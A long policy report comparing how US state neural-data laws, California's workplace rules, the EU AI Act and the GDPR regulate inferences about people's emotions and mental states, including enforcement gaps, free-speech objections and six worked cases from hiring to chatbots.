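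No French sanction for emotion recognition is confirmed. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, imposed 83 sanctions in 2025, including 78 fines. Its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists cookies, employee monitoring and data security as the main subjects. Employee monitoring could include emotion recognition.

### A very small number of cases

European data protection authorities had imposed 191 fines over employee data by May 2026, totaling more than €360 million, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Employment* (2026). The only confirmed decisions on emotion inference are one fine, which mainly concerned customers, and one warning. Other decisions may exist, particularly ones that authorities did not publish or that only local media reported.

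The AI Act's ban has an even shorter enforcement record. In spring 2026, the trade publication UC Today still expected the first major enforcement case later that year (*EU AI Act Shock*). Italy's decree setting out national authorities' powers under the Act was still a draft in July, when Garante Privacy (2026) gave its opinion on it. The Myndoor warning is therefore weak evidence of how a regulator would enforce the ban, especially against a company that analyses faces or voices.

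The two decisions also leave most kinds of mental-state inference untested, because both concern passing states such as anger and stress. Neither settles whether an employer may infer that someone intends to resign or has an unstable personality. The Italian authority acted on press reports, and the Hungarian authority found the bank's system while looking into something else, so neither investigation began with a complaint about the emotion analysis from someone the software had assessed.

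## Who can enforce these rules, and can a breach be detected?

Public authorities enforce most of the rules on mental-state inference, and people can seldom sue a company for assessing their minds. The GDPR is the main exception. Under every law, though, someone first has to find out that the inference happened. A rejected job applicant cannot tell whether a screening service scored her as emotionally unstable or a manager preferred someone else.

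| Law | How a person might find out | Who can act | What they must prove | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State neural data laws | Privacy notice, consent request or access request | Attorney general, and in California also the privacy agency | The data count as neural and the company broke a duty | Penalties and orders |
| California's workplace law | The law requires no notice | Labor Commissioner or public prosecutor | An AI tool inferred an employee's emotional state or collected neural data | Penalties and orders |
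| EU AI Act | Notice of emotion recognition and, from December 2027, of high-risk tools such as hiring software | National authorities | The system falls under a ban, or the company broke a duty | Fines, corrections, sometimes an explanation |
| GDPR | Notice or access request | Data protection authority, or the person herself in court | A breach and, for compensation, damage | Fines, deletion, compensation |

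### Attorneys general and private suits in the United States

*Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025) names the attorney general as the enforcer in Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. California's privacy agency and Colorado's district attorneys can also enforce their states' laws. Californians may sue a company themselves only over a data breach. If a headset company sold a customer's mood scores without permission, she would have to persuade a public official to take up the case. The Colorado and Connecticut laws exempt workforce data, so officials there could not help with data about her as a worker.

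No enforcement of a neural data clause has been confirmed in any of the four states. The laws are new, and Connecticut's took effect only in July 2026. Their wording may also discourage officials with limited budgets, who have easier privacy cases to bring. A Colorado prosecutor would have to overcome the argument that the law covers only data used for identification. A Montana prosecutor would first have to show that a headset maker counts as an "entity" under a law on genetic testing.

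The Federal Trade Commission has a general power over unfair or deceptive practices, as well as narrower rules that Antonopoulos expects to cover neural data, such as the one on breaches of health data. Its most useful remedy for inference may be an order to delete a model, because a company ordered to delete only the recordings can keep whatever it trained on them. In 2021 the commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos.

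Private lawsuits can add to enforcement, as they have in Illinois. The state's 2008 law on biometric data lets people sue without proving a financial loss, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about recognising faces in users' photos. Companies resist such suits because the damages can be very large. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that the restaurant chain White Castle could be liable for every scan of an employee's fingerprint. The company estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion. Legislators amended the law the next year so that a person can recover damages only once for repeated scans.

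Two Illinois bills introduced in 2026 would extend private lawsuits to neural data, according to Cooley. SB 2994 would let people claim at least $2,500 for a negligent violation and at least $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Under HB 5179, a court would presume at least $10,000 in damage if a company unlawfully passed someone's neural data to a third party. Fixed sums would help because few people could calculate a dollar value for the harm of having their mood exposed. Neither bill is confirmed as law.

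Vermont's H.814 became law in May 2026, but legislators had removed nearly everything that would have made it enforceable. The original bill required written consent before a company recorded neural data from a brain-computer interface, set penalties of up to $10,000 and let consumers sue. The enacted version, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), recognises six rights, including "mental and neural data privacy" and freedom of thought. It defines none of them, imposes no duties on companies and names no enforcer. An advisory council must propose definitions and protections by 15 January 2027.

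A separate Vermont privacy law from the same year treats neural data as sensitive, but only the attorney general can enforce it. For the first 18 months, starting in January 2028, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking further action, according to the National Law Review. A chance to fix the problem is reasonable when a privacy notice is badly written, but it helps much less when a company has already sold someone's mood score, because the buyer still has it. An earlier Vermont privacy bill included a limited right to sue, but it was vetoed and legislators failed to override the veto, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

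### California's workplace penalties

California's AB 1883 restricts AI tools that infer workers' emotions. Its author removed the private right of action in the Senate Appropriations Committee, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)*. In the final text from the California State Assembly, one clause mentions an employee recovering a penalty, but the enforcement clauses name only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Workers might still be able to sue under the state's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees seek civil penalties on the state's behalf for Labor Code breaches. AB 1883 does not mention that act, so a court may have to decide whether it applies.

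The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalty is at most $500 per violation, but Barnes & Thornburg point out that the total depends on what counts as one violation. A call centre that analyses the emotions of 200 employees on each of 20 working days would face a maximum of $100,000 if each employee counts as one violation, or $2 million if each employee counts as one violation per day. The Labor Commissioner can also order temporary relief during an investigation, and a court can award punitive damages.

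The final text restricts surveillance tools only when an employer uses them "on employees", so the job applicant probably cannot rely on it.

Another California law signed the same day may make some inferences easier to trace. Xinhua reports that under SB 947, an employer who relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a human corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. A dismissed worker's lawyer could then request that information. But an employer could still use a hostility score to decide whom to watch more closely.

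### The AI Act's national authorities

Each EU country must appoint at least one market surveillance authority. The term comes from product safety law, where it means a body that checks goods already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them, so a trade union could report an employer whose workers were afraid to complain themselves.

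Many EU countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for appointing authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that by 17 June 2026 nine of the 27 member states had appointed both a market surveillance authority and the separate authority that approves testing bodies. Another 12 had appointed one of the two or announced plans, and six had appointed neither. In March, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) counted only eight countries on the Commission's list of contact points, though that list has left out Denmark, which made its appointments in August 2025.

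*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) recorded 41 market surveillance authorities in September across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The count does not show how many have the staff to investigate. Denmark's digital agency, the Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in September that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Which bans it checked and whether it found a breach are unconfirmed.

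Some countries have given the main role to bodies other than those that have already dealt with emotion inference. Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank, but the country's market surveillance authority is a government minister. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, warned Myndoor, but the national cybersecurity agency is the market surveillance authority. Both data protection authorities can still enforce the GDPR. An employee who suspects that a camera is tracking her anger may therefore have to choose between two regulators, and the one that knows more about emotion inference may not be the one that enforces the ban.

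The AI Act's maximum fine for breaking its newest ban, on sexual deepfakes, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The same maximum applies to the bans on inferring emotions and beliefs. Breaches of the duties on high-risk systems and notices carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000 for selling banned emotion recognition.

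### What the injured person gets

A complaint under the AI Act may lead to a fine, but the Act gives the person who complained no compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove what caused a loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The AI Act's main individual remedy is the right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies when an employer or other deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and she thinks the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right could help the applicant even if a manager also interviewed her. But it covers only high-risk systems, and until the high-risk rules start in December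 2027, an employer could argue that it owes no explanation.

The GDPR gives her more ways to enforce the rules. She can complain to a data protection authority, challenge the authority's decision in court, or sue the company directly. The company must also be able to show that it complied, which helps her when all the evidence is on its servers.

A breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must have suffered damage, though it need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The EU Court of Justice held this in 2023 (C-300/21) in the case of the man whom Austria's postal company had marked as likely to favour a political party. He had sought €1,000 for the upset. The job applicant could therefore claim for distress without proving that she would otherwise have got the job. She would need that proof to recover lost wages, and the employer could usually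 say that other candidates were better.

### What an investigator could find

Someone who wears a headset at least knows that it is there. Software that analyses old posts gives its subject nothing to notice.

Companies that sell scores are the easiest to catch. Few employers will pay for a number they cannot interpret, so a vendor has to explain somewhere that a low "engagement" score means a worker is probably unhappy or about to resign. An investigator can compare the sales material with the label in the software.

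It can be unclear whether a product infers emotions. Burger King's AI assistant, Patty, works through employees' headsets and can identify when they use phrases associated with friendliness. The company described it as a tool for coaching, not for tracking individual employees, HR Dive reports. A tool like this records behaviour if it only counts how often someone says "thank you", but it infers an emotional state if it tells a manager that the employee seems resentful. To find out which it does, an investigator would have to see the manager's screen and learn how managers use the tool.

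A platform that uses inferences only inside its own systems needs no sales material, and if its staff never discussed what the numbers mean, there is no incriminating memo to find.

An investigator could still test the system from outside. Suppose she sends a screening service 1,000 pairs of job applications that are identical except that one in each pair hints at low mood. If the service rejects 300 of the applications with the hints and 200 of those without, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. This would show that signs of low mood affect hiring, but not that the service infers mood, because the software might just penalise negative words. The result would therefore be strong evidence of a breach if the law prohibits that effect on hiring, but weaker evidence if it prohibits inferring mood.

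### User models inside a chatbot

A breach is hardest to prove with language models, because a model may represent a user's state without it appearing in the output. The model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers called activations, which shape its next words. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, that could estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different kind of user, the chatbot's answers changed too.

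Those attributes are not mental states. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Ala Tak and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It identifies where several open models process emotion when they read people's descriptions of events, and shows that intervening on this processing changes the emotions in the models' output.

Research that probes models' internal activations weakens a company's defence that it kept no score, since the information may exist inside the model anyway. But a successful probe shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it. If changing the activations changes the model's answers, that is better evidence of use. A probe trained on observers' labels also has the same problem as any other emotion classifier, because the labels may not match what the person felt.

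Investigators would also need access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Commission's summary of national authorities' powers mentions source code, but a language model's source code shows very little about what it has learned. An authority would have to run the model itself or require the company to run tests. The tests should use invented conversations, because probing real ones for signs of depression would create the kind of record that the law is meant to limit.

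Even good access to a model would not settle what counts as a breach. Almost any capable chatbot probably represents something about a user's mood, because it has to detect that she is upset to answer kindly. A ban on such representations would cover nearly every chatbot and be close to unenforceable. An investigator could more easily prove how a company uses information about mood. If the company attaches a probe to the model and stores the readings, passes them to an advertiser or uses them to set prices, it leaves code and records that the investigator can demand.

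High-risk systems in the EU will have to keep logs once those rules apply, which should help detect breaches involving hiring software. The AI Act does not require the provider of a text-only companion chatbot to keep such logs, though the provider may learn far more about a user than an employer could.

### When consent is a weak safeguard

Consent can work when people lose nothing by refusing, as when someone chooses a mood-tracking app and can delete it. It works badly for an applicant who needs a job. Mathews reports that Montana forbids a company to give a consumer's neural data to her employer without her express consent, but an employer could ask every applicant for that consent. Illinois SB 2994 would protect applicants better because it would generally forbid employers to request the data. California's AB 1883 likewise has no exception for consent, so workers cannot waive its protection.

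Asking for consent more often does not solve the problem. Mathews advises companies to handle Montana's many separate consents and the other three states' rules with checkboxes in a single sign-up sequence. This is sensible legal advice, but a customer who has just opened a new headset will probably tick the boxes without much thought.

Platforms can also make refusal harder over time. In The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, Nita Farahany predicts that companies will first sell neural sensors as an option and later build them in, just as buyers can no longer get an Apple Watch without a heart-rate sensor. She notes that Meta currently keeps its neural wristband's data on the device but could quickly change its terms.

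Farahany also describes an experiment in which researchers hid prompts in a video game that people played using a neural headset. The players' brain responses helped reveal their PIN codes and addresses. Consent to play the game could not have covered this, because the players did not consciously see the prompts.

The best-known evidence about companies' own promises dates from April 2024, before any of the four state laws took effect. The Neurorights Foundation reviewed the privacy policies of 30 companies that sold neurotechnology directly to consumers and found that 29 appeared to have access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits. Just over half explicitly let customers withdraw consent, and only 14 let them delete their data. Privacy policies show what companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than they actually do.

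The three senators behind the MIND Act cited the review in April 2025, when they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry. There is no confirmed repeat of the review, so nobody can use it to tell whether the state laws improved companies' policies.

### The free speech objection

American companies could also challenge limits on inference under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Their best precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), another case from Vermont. Pharmacies sold records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to decide how to pitch their products. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and barred drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented.

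The US Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law six to three. The majority objected that it singled out marketing and drug companies, while others could use the same records for other purposes. The Court also wrote that creating and disseminating information counts as speech. A screening service could argue that its personality scores are information it has created, and that the government may not forbid them because of their content. A consent exception would not answer this argument, since Vermont's law had one.

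The First Amendment objection is a greater threat to a source-neutral rule than to a neural data law. A source-neutral rule applies to a claim because of its content, namely that it is about somebody's mind, and in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) the Supreme Court held that laws that depend on a message's content normally face the strictest review. A neural data law depends on how a company obtained the information, so a state can more easily defend it as content-neutral.

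One reply is that *Sorrell* concerned an unusually selective law. The majority said a privacy law allowing disclosure in only a few justified circumstances would be a different case. Courts have also upheld limits on commercial profiling. In 2001 a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission stop the credit agency Trans Union from selling marketing lists based on people's credit records. In 2021 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss a case against Clearview AI, which had made faceprints from photos on the public internet. The judge agreed the First Amendment was relevant but applied a less strict test because the state's biometric law did not target a particular message.

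The reply is strongest when a law controls how an employer treats staff and applicants. Rejecting an applicant is an act, and governments already forbid employers to reject people on many grounds. The reply is weakest when a law bans inferences in general, because such a ban could stop a journalist from using software to study a president's mood in speeches. Legislators could exempt journalists and researchers, but Vermont's law failed partly because it treated some speakers better than others. They would be safer limiting the rule to relationships where one side has power over the other, such as employment or lending, so that it did not apply to the journalist.

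## How do the two approaches treat the same cases?

European data protection law applies in some form to all six cases below, while a neural data statute clearly applies to only one. The EU AI Act has specific rules for four of them. It probably has none for a platform that infers people's politics from their browsing, or for a chatbot that estimates from text whether a user is suicidal. Some laws even require companies to make the chatbot's inference.

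The table uses the GDPR as the example of general data protection law, and California's neural data clause because it covers job applicants. "Untested" marks an answer that depends on an interpretation no court has confirmed.

| Case | California's neural data clause | Chile's brain data clause | EU AI Act | GDPR | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer buys an instability score from a headset | Applies to the recording, and probably to the score (untested); applicant can limit use | Probably applies; a court could order deletion (untested) | Ban if instability is an emotion (untested); otherwise high-risk | Applies; access, objection, compensation | Use old posts instead |
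| 2. Employer buys the same score from the applicant's writing | Does not apply | Probably does not apply (untested) | High-risk; ban only on a literal reading (untested) | Same as case 1 | Sell the software as a general writing tool |
| 3. Shop camera reads customers' moods | Does not apply | Probably does not apply (untested) | Notice now; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Applies; legal basis, notice, objection | Measure the room's noise instead of faces |
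| 4. Platform infers politics from browsing to target advertising | Does not apply | Probably does not apply (untested) | Probably no specific duty (untested) | Usually explicit consent; absolute right to stop profiling for marketing | Replace political labels with "interests" |
| 5. Police software claims to detect deceit or intent | Does not apply to police | Probably applies if the software uses brain data (untested) | High-risk; ban if it predicts crime solely from a profile | A separate EU directive covers police data | Score places instead of people |
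| 6. Chatbot estimates a user's suicidal intent | Does not apply | Probably does not apply (untested) | No specific duty for text; voice analysis may be high-risk | Usually explicit consent, because the estimate concerns health | Stop looking for signs of distress |

The laws also start to protect people at different times. The AI Act's bans and high-risk duties apply before a company sells or uses a system. The GDPR requires a legal basis before a company draws an inference, and gives people rights afterwards. California's clause applies only if the consumer objects, so it does little for an applicant who does not know about her score. In Chile, Guido Girardi had to go to court after the headset company had stored his data, but before he had suffered any loss.

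### The headset and the old posts

In the headset case, California's clause may protect the brain recording but not the score. Horiuchi points out that a measurement of the nervous system can qualify as neural data, while whether a score derived from it also qualifies depends on each statute's wording. The employer would probably receive only the score, so if a court held that "emotionally unstable" was a conclusion and not neural data, the applicant could limit what the screening service did with her recording but not what the employer did with the score.

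She reasonably replies that California's definition excludes information that a business infers from nonneural sources. That exclusion would make little sense if the definition never covered inferences, so it suggests that the definition covers inferences from neural information.

The AI Act could protect her earlier, by keeping the product off the market. That depends on whether instability is an emotion and whether a headset collects biometric data. The European Commission thinks a headset does, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies a weakness in the Commission's reasoning. Under Recital 14, the Act's definition of biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's narrower one, which covers only data that can identify someone. If a court followed the recital closely, the ban might not cover a headset that reads emotions but cannot identify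 its wearer.

In *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, Elizalde Carranza defends the broader definition, arguing that the Act addresses uses of biometric data other than identifying people. This reading is more likely because lawmakers left the identification condition out of the definition itself, and a recital cannot normally override the article it explains.

If the service switches from the headset to the applicant's old posts, she loses the protection of California's neural data clause, any claim under Chile's clause and, on the Commission's reading, the protection of the AI Act's emotion ban. She keeps her GDPR rights, and the AI Act's rules on hiring software still apply.

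Those hiring rules are fairly hard to escape. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) closes several routes:

- Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for.
- A vendor cannot split the software into harmless-looking parts, since the Commission would assess them together if they jointly influence a decision.
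- The exemption for minor tasks, such as narrow procedural ones, is not available to a system that profiles people.

The remaining way to avoid the high-risk rules depends on the system's intended purpose, which its provider defines. A vendor could sell software that describes a writer's "communication style" without mentioning hiring, and leave employers to discover that use themselves. The Act partly addresses this, because a deployer who uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, so the employer would have to document and test software it did not build. A careful employer would refuse to buy the software on those terms, but a careless one might not realise it had taken on these duties.

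### The shop camera

A camera that reads customers' moods uses no brain data, so California's clause would not apply, and Chile's probably would not either. The AI Act allows the camera but requires notice to customers and, from December 2027, high-risk safeguards.

The same camera will usually also film the staff, whose emotions the employer may not infer. The European Commission accepts that systems aimed at the public cannot completely avoid this. It gives the example of security staff at a stadium, and says the ban does not cover such systems as long as employees are not their main target and suffer no adverse effects. A shop could abuse this exception by buying a camera meant for customers and pointing it at the tills. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the Commission's treatment of mixed settings superficial. It also says it is unclear whether the ban covers software that infers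 emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also reports the speakers' moods.

Data protection law can help the staff here. In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian authority said a company must weigh employees' interests separately from customers', because employees are in a subordinate position. A shop that had justified using the camera on customers would therefore need a second justification for using it on cashiers.

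The AI Act lists examples of emotions, but neither it nor the Commission's guidelines distinguishes an emotion, such as anger at a long queue, from a mood that lasts all day. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it is therefore unclear whether the workplace ban covers mood detection. A court would probably treat a low mood as an emotion, since the Commission wants "emotion" read broadly and already classes a watch that reports sadness or boredom as emotion recognition.

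The shop could avoid much of this by measuring the atmosphere without assessing individuals. The European Commission says that analysing the general noise and mood level of a place does not infer a particular person's emotions. This does not apply to averaging individual results. In its later draft, the Commission treats a concert system as emotion recognition because the system screens individual audience members, even though the organisers only want to know which area is becoming aggressive.

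A shop that replaced its camera with a noise meter would escape the rules, but its customers would also benefit because the shop would no longer infer how any individual customer felt. The applicant gets no comparable benefit when a screening service switches from analyzing her brain data to analyzing her posts.

### Political beliefs and advertising

The AI Act and the GDPR differ most over political targeting. The AI Act bans inferring political opinions from biometric data, but this ban does not cover inferences from browsing history.

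The AI Act's high-risk list offers another possible route, because it includes systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote (European Union, 2024). It excludes systems whose output voters do not directly see, such as tools that organise a campaign's logistics. A platform could argue that the exclusion applies because voters see an advertisement but not the platform's estimate of their politics. The reply is that if an AI system chooses each person's advertisement, that choice is an output the voter sees.

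The platform has a better argument about intention, because it sells targeting to anyone who pays and may not intend to influence votes. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) makes a similar point in criticising the Act, saying that political microtargeting hardly fits its narrow definitions. The Partnership had recommended that the Commission clarify them. Even a generous interpretation of the definitions would not cover an advertiser selling lorry insurance to likely conservatives, because that has nothing to do with voting.

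The GDPR treats an estimate of someone's politics as special category data, so the platform would usually need explicit consent. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show advertisements based on profiling with special category data, even with consent. The EU's regulation on political advertising bans using such profiling to target political messages online. Together, these laws prohibit most of what the platform wants to do, which the AI Act barely mentions.

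Californians have much less protection. The state's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs but not political opinions. A user can ask to see the platform's profile of her and stop its sale, but only if she knows she has these rights.

The platform could drop the label "conservative" and target people "interested in hunting and country music", or let a model find users who resemble a party's existing supporters. The EU Court of Justice has held that a company's intentions do not decide whether data reveal something sensitive, so changing the label should not be a legal defence. It might still help the platform avoid enforcement in practice, because an investigator would have to examine who was in the group to show that it was political.

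### Police software

Most of the laws in the table do not cover police. California's clause applies only to businesses. When police investigate crimes, a separate EU directive on police data applies instead of the GDPR. That directive allows police to process sensitive data when strictly necessary, if they have a legal basis and safeguards. It also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on such data.

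The AI Act distinguishes between two outputs the software might produce. One is a finding that a suspect is lying about a past event. The Act lists polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk, and separately lists systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence. The second entry could cover software that rates a written statement as deceptive, so police would not necessarily avoid the high-risk rules by analysing a suspect's words instead of her face. They could not avoid the rules by hiring a private company either, because the list includes systems used on their behalf.

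A claim that someone intends to commit a crime is about the future, so making it may breach the ban on predicting crime solely from a profile or personality assessment. The European Commission would allow software that flags suspicious, dangerous behaviour in a crowd if a person then meaningfully assesses the flagged behaviour.

Police could redesign the software to score streets instead of people, since the ban does not cover predictions about places. If they used a street's score to judge a person who lived there, the European Commission would treat the system as making predictions about that person. The ban also does not cover predictions of minor administrative offences, such as petty traffic violations.

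A constitutional right might add the most protection in cases of brain-based lie detection. Elizalde Carranza reports that two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, claimed to detect lies from brain scans with 88% accuracy. Researchers have also tried to predict rearrest from activity in a brain region involved in impulse control, she reports. The AI Act would allow a brain-based lie detector but regulate it. A suspect in Chile could argue that the police had violated her mental integrity and the constitution's protection for information from her brain. No Chilean court has decided such a case, and her argument would be weaker if the police had used a camera instead of a brain scan.

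Bouchagiar (2026), in *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque*, proposes a broader right to "opacity", which would have no exceptions and would protect from the state any emotions that other people cannot see. He thinks classifying inferred emotions as sensitive data is not enough, because police could still rely on exceptions such as the public interest. He also wants courts to refuse evidence from emotional surveillance.

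Excluding the evidence would remove one reason for using a lie detector in an interview, but officers would still have an incentive to use one when deciding whom to investigate, so Bouchagiar also wants a ban on use. The limit to invisible states is sensible, because an officer can already see that someone is about to throw a punch. But the limit would be hard to apply to a system that combines visible gestures with a tiny change in the voice.

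### When the law requires inference

A chatbot cannot offer help to a suicidal user unless it recognises that she may be suicidal. Lawmakers in California and New York have therefore made some detection compulsory for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer them to crisis services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

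California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, bars companies from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

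In California, a user can sue an AI companion company that fails to respond when she says she is suicidal, but she generally cannot sue it under the state's privacy law for secretly estimating her mood.

Both laws refer to what users express, which limits how much inference they require. Software can recognize suicidal thoughts in "I want to kill myself" with very little inference, but it needs much more when a user mentions that she has paid her debts and found a new home for her dog. It is untested whether New York's "reasonable efforts" include noticing the second kind of message. A cautious company would look for both kinds, which would mean continuously assessing every user's state of mind.

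China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules on humanlike AI. The draft would require companies to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It is unconfirmed whether the final rules kept these duties in the same form.

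A mistake has very different consequences under these laws. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement could alter its figures significantly.

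If a detector found 90% of those 1.2 million people and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, it would flag 1.08 million users correctly and almost 8 million incorrectly, so only about 12% of the people it flagged would have shown those signs. These mistakes are tolerable if the chatbot just displays a helpline number, but much less so if someone phones each flagged user's family. China's draft reduces this danger by reserving human contact for explicit statements, but its broader duty to assess emotions would still generate a lot of sensitive information.

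Under European law, by contrast, an estimate that someone is suicidal is very probably health data, so a company would usually need that person's explicit consent. The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's life, but for health data it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Whether an acute crisis makes someone incapable is untested. A company could ask users for consent when they sign up, but the people most at risk might refuse.

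The Future of Privacy Forum notes that if the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education also covers intentions, it could cover suicidal intentions. A university counselling chatbot that checked students' voices for signs of suicidal intentions would then need the exception for medical or safety reasons. The university should have a strong safety argument, but it could not use the results to decide which students stay on a course.

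A company could avoid the detection laws by presenting its chatbot as a productivity tool instead of a companion, and the European restrictions by not looking for distress. If it didn't look for distress, it would know less about its users' minds, but it could leave a suicidal user without help.

A better approach would require detection and restrict what happens to the result. The chatbot could show a crisis hotline number and discard the estimate, keeping only an anonymous count like the one California requires. Advertisers, insurers and employers would never receive the estimate.

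### The two approaches side by side

The rights-based laws that focus on the brain apply to brain data across different settings. California's clause can apply to a headset used in a job application or a game, and Chile's could apply in a police station as well. These laws give people a claim over the recording even if nobody has misused it. But they do little in the other five cases unless the company or police force uses brain data.

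Calling something a right does not guarantee that its holder can enforce it. Girardi could go to court himself, but a Californian must rely on a public official.

The AI Act covers behaviour in two ways. Its rules on emotion depend mainly on biometric data, so a company can often avoid them by analysing words instead. Its rules on hiring and policing depend mostly on what a system is for, so they can cover both the applicant's writing and a suspect's statement. These rules are harder to evade by changing the data, but they protect people only in the settings the Act lists. The Act also offers the person less, with at most a notice or an explanation and no compensation.

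Elizalde Carranza concludes that the AI Act may make new neurorights unnecessary, because it regulates the AI on which many neurotechnologies depend. The argument is strong for the employer's headset, since a ban that stops the sale is better for the applicant than a right to object afterwards. It is weaker elsewhere, because the Act allows shops and police to infer emotions and excludes military and national security uses, research before a product reaches the market, and personal use. A man who used a headset app to check whether his wife was angry would have no duties under the Act, but the company that sold him the app would.

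General data protection law covers the most cases and gives people the most remedies, although it does not fit neatly into either approach. It treats the applicant's two scores alike and restricts the political targeting that the AI Act leaves unrestricted. Its weakness is clearest in the case of the shop camera, where the shop itself first judges whether its interests outweigh its customers'.

The EU Court of Justice could still change several of these answers. If the court read the workplace ban literally, the AI Act too would probably treat the applicant's two scores alike. If it adopted the narrower definition of biometric data, many shop cameras as well as headsets would fall outside the rules on emotion recognition.

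## Can rights and risk tiers be combined in one rule?

A single rule could cover claims about people's minds whatever data they came from, give people some control over those claims, and set stricter duties where the stakes are higher. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, recommended the main elements in November 2025, and Horiuchi developed them into a detailed scheme in August 2026. Neither document is legally binding, and there is no confirmed trial of the scheme. The main alternative would regulate only harmful uses, which is simpler but gives people less control over a claim before somebody uses it.

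### What UNESCO recommended

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 11 November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can base their own policies on.

According to Horiuchi, paragraph 17 asks governments to apply the same ethical principles to neural data and to other data that allow inferences about mental states. An explainer from UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples, all of which come from sensors worn on the body or pointed at it. The wording also covers the old posts of the job applicant whom a screening service scores as emotionally unstable, but a government could easily follow the recommendation while considering only sensor data.

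Paragraph 83 recommends risk-based, tiered regulation but does not specify the number of tiers or what belongs in each. Paragraphs 85 and 86 recommend that governments consider treating all data that allow mental-state inference as sensitive. Companies would then need explicit opt-in consent or another legal basis to share such data. These paragraphs also address targeted advertising without consent and companies that require people to provide data to get a product or service.

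The recommendation is more specific about work. It asks governments to bar employers from using such data for purposes workers have not agreed to, and from sharing it outside the business without workers' explicit approval. This would cover stress inferred from chat messages as well as from a headset. Some of the recommendation's other limits are narrower. *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, reports that the recommendation asks states to ban manipulative uses of neural data in recommender systems, which leaves out manipulation based on browsing history.

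Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* says the recommendation is valuable because it sets a shared baseline and encourages domestic reform. The paper suggests that legislatures let people contest AI inferences about their thoughts or feelings when those inferences have material consequences. A legislature that agreed would still have to decide which inferences people could contest and what each party would have to do.

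### When Horiuchi's scheme applies

Horiuchi uses a trigger, a test of whether the rule applies, to decide which inferences count. It has the same three parts as his definition of mental-state inference: technology produces or shapes a representation, somebody treats it as evidence about a mind, and the person is identifiable. The trigger also applies if somebody has only set up the technology to produce such a representation, so duties can begin before any score exists. A company that designs a chatbot to draw revealing answers out of applicants would have duties before the first conversation, while a company whose general-purpose model merely could infer personality would not.

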